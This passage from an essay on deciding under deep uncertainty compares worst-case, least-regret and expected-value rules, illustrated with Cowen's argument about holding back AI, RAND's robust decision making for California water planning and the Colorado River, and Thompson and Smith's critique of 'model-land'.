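In the factory example, the cautious plan can't lose more than 20. Cowen denied that society has such an option with AI, because he thought society couldn't stand still and holding back had its own dangers. We can represent his point by adding a third future, in which holding back leads to disaster, perhaps because a hostile country develops the technology first.

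| | No break | Harmful break | Holding back backfires | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 | 80 |
| Hold back | 6 | −20 | −90 | −90 | 100 |

The two rules now lead to different choices. Holding back still has the less severe worst outcome, but going ahead has the smaller maximum regret. If the new loss is below 70, both rules lead to holding back, and if it is above 100, both lead to going ahead. If nobody knows how large the loss could be, neither rule can be used to choose.

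An advocate on either side could therefore change the recommendation by describing a worse disaster, however unlikely. This removes the automatic case for caution, but Cowen would still need to show that the dangers of holding back are large or likely enough to justify going ahead.

### Testing a plan against many futures

The rules so far take the plans as given. *Robust decision making*, a method from RAND, is mainly a way of finding better plans. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

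1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available choices and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to simulate how a plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The decision-makers revise the plan to deal with those conditions, or weigh up whether the protection is worth its cost.

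They repeat the cycle until they are satisfied with a plan. The plan should do reasonably well in most futures, but it doesn't have to be the best in any one of them.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California, tried the method on its 2005 plan. The agency had intended to increase its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent, but had not considered climate change. RAND simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate, which was the agency's threshold for failure.

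The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, but only a combination of three led to failure. Rain and snow had to decline by at least 10 per cent, the share of that water reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The agency could cope with any one of these alone.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This plan failed in only about 30 futures. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water at the outset reduced the failures to 25, and the agency chose that version. A plan with every available improvement would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

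Most of the benefit came from being able to change course, as it did for the no-change forecaster after a shift in the average. Both approaches depend on having time to react, so checking every five years helps against a slow decline in rainfall but would do little against a disaster that was complete before the next check.

The 25 failures also come from a model, and nobody knows how often the plan would fail in reality. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough enough?* that the method is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run effects. Existing studies look instead at how decision-makers use and perceive it.

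The Bureau of Reclamation has applied similar methods to the Colorado River, testing each option in 400 futures. It had spent two decades trying to improve its predictions of the river's flow, with limited success, and it says earlier probability forecasts contributed to inadequate protection against drought. Its analysis also found that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs, so sometimes no available plan is robust. The seven states that share the river did not agree on long-term rules after four years of talks. RAND says the method helped to build consensus in the Inland Empire, but knowing more about where plans fail doesn't settle who should give up water.

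### Who chooses the futures?

Analysts often claim they can do all this without saying how likely each future is. Slides on the Colorado River published by CWEMF (2024), a Californian forum for water modellers, describe sampling a wide range of conditions "without assigning likelihood beforehand". Some of the futures came from combining patterns in ancient climate records with 112 projections from climate models, then selecting those that differed most from one another.

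Critics reply that counting futures still relies on an assumption about likelihood. An analyst who prefers a plan because it fails in 25 futures instead of 120 is treating the futures as equally likely. If the agency had added 400 futures in which rainfall stays the same, the original plan would have failed in 120 of 600, or 20 per cent instead of 60, although nobody had learned anything about rain. Alexander's objection to listing possible fates for the alien starship applies here too.

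Mogensen and Thorstad consider a philosophical reply in which an analyst counts probability functions instead of futures. The analyst counts how many of the functions in an imprecise credence give a plan an acceptable expected value. On some accounts of such credences, no single function in the set is the correct one, so giving more weight to one part of the set doesn't imply that the truth probably lies there. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing the reply is. It fails for ordinary applications, because exactly one of the simulated futures, or something close to it, will happen.

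A more practical answer is to keep searching for weaknesses but drop the overall count. The agency's plan fails when three conditions occur together, and adding 400 wet futures would not change that. The bureau similarly reports results separately for four levels of river flow, the lowest at least 15 per cent below the driest decade on record. Readers can then decide how seriously to take the driest group. They still depend on the analysts to include the right futures, since leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

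Analysts can also ask how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. Lempert and his colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that the most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of values for both, and the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any compensation above zero.

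Used this way, the method still requires judgements of likelihood but makes them easier. The manufacturer only has to judge whether the chance of a break is above 4.8 per cent, not whether it is 10 or 30 per cent.

### Leaving model-land

Every simulated future comes from a model, and a model without a banking system can't produce a banking collapse. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions hold and researchers judge simulations against other simulations. They call an important event that a model cannot produce a "Big Surprise". Running the model more times doesn't show how likely such an event is.

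Improving the model may not help. Thompson and Smith argue that in many complex systems a slight error in a model's equations eventually makes its probability forecasts badly wrong, even if the starting measurements are perfect. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect, by analogy with the Butterfly Effect, in which a small error in the starting conditions grows. Adding detail can make a model less accurate, so waiting for a better one may be a mistake, particularly if delay is harmful.

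They suggest two ways to judge how far to trust a model. For tasks like weather forecasting, modellers can make many out-of-sample predictions and learn how far ahead the model is useful. Today's weather models, for example, are less informative about a date next year than the historical range of temperatures for that time of year. For tasks like predicting the climate of 2100, too few results will arrive in time to check the model, so experts have to judge how well it represents the world and state what it leaves out.

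In 2013, the UN's climate panel used expert judgement to allow for more uncertainty than its models showed. The models gave a range for global temperature in 2100 that contained 90 per cent of their results, but the panel's experts put the chance of the real temperature falling outside that range at about 33 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

Thompson and Smith also reject the common defence that a model is the best available. If it is not good enough for the decision, they advise setting it aside and relying on other information. This is sound advice, but the decision then depends on expert judgement whose quality nobody can score. The panel was more honest about the uncertainty in giving two-thirds rather than 90 per cent, but forecasts for 2100 have no track record to show that two-thirds is right.

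### Acting on a best guess

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not determine all the probabilities. As Mogensen and Thorstad report, he still thinks policymakers should use their best estimates and maximise expected value. A good argument for this is that a rule that ignores likelihood discards whatever people know about it. Under the worst-case rule, the manufacturer would make the same choice whether the chance of a break was 40 per cent or one in a billion.

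A best guess can also include the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose the manufacturer's model puts the chance of a break at 1 per cent, but he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 40 per cent. His overall probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40, or 4.9 per cent, just enough to favour protection. Expected value doesn't require him to act on the most plausible figure alone, which would have led him to ignore the danger. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a more general point made by the statistician Leonard Savage, that anyone who can assign weights to rival probabilities can combine them into one.

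The best argument against Broome is that the weights may be arbitrary. If the manufacturer puts the chance that his model is wrong at 9 per cent instead of 10, the overall probability of a break falls to 4.5 per cent and the unprotected plan becomes the better one. If the probability is really 40 per cent, that plan has an expected loss of 34, compared with 4.4 for the protected plan. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, argues that optimising with possibly faulty probabilities guarantees nothing, and that under severe uncertainty rationality may only rule out some options. It would rule out a third plan that gained 5 or lost 30, for instance, because the protected plan does better with or without a break.

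In this example the disagreement need not matter much. At 4.5 per cent the unprotected plan is ahead by only about 0.2, so even someone who trusts his best guess gives up very little by choosing protection. The disagreement matters more when protection is expensive. If the protected plan gained only 1 without a break, it would have the higher expected value only if the probability of a break were above about 10 per cent. With a best guess of 4.9 per cent, the manufacturer would give up about 4.6 in expected value by choosing protection, nearly half of what the unprotected plan earns without a break. Broome would advise him to refuse protection, but under either the worst-case or the least-regret rule he would still choose it.
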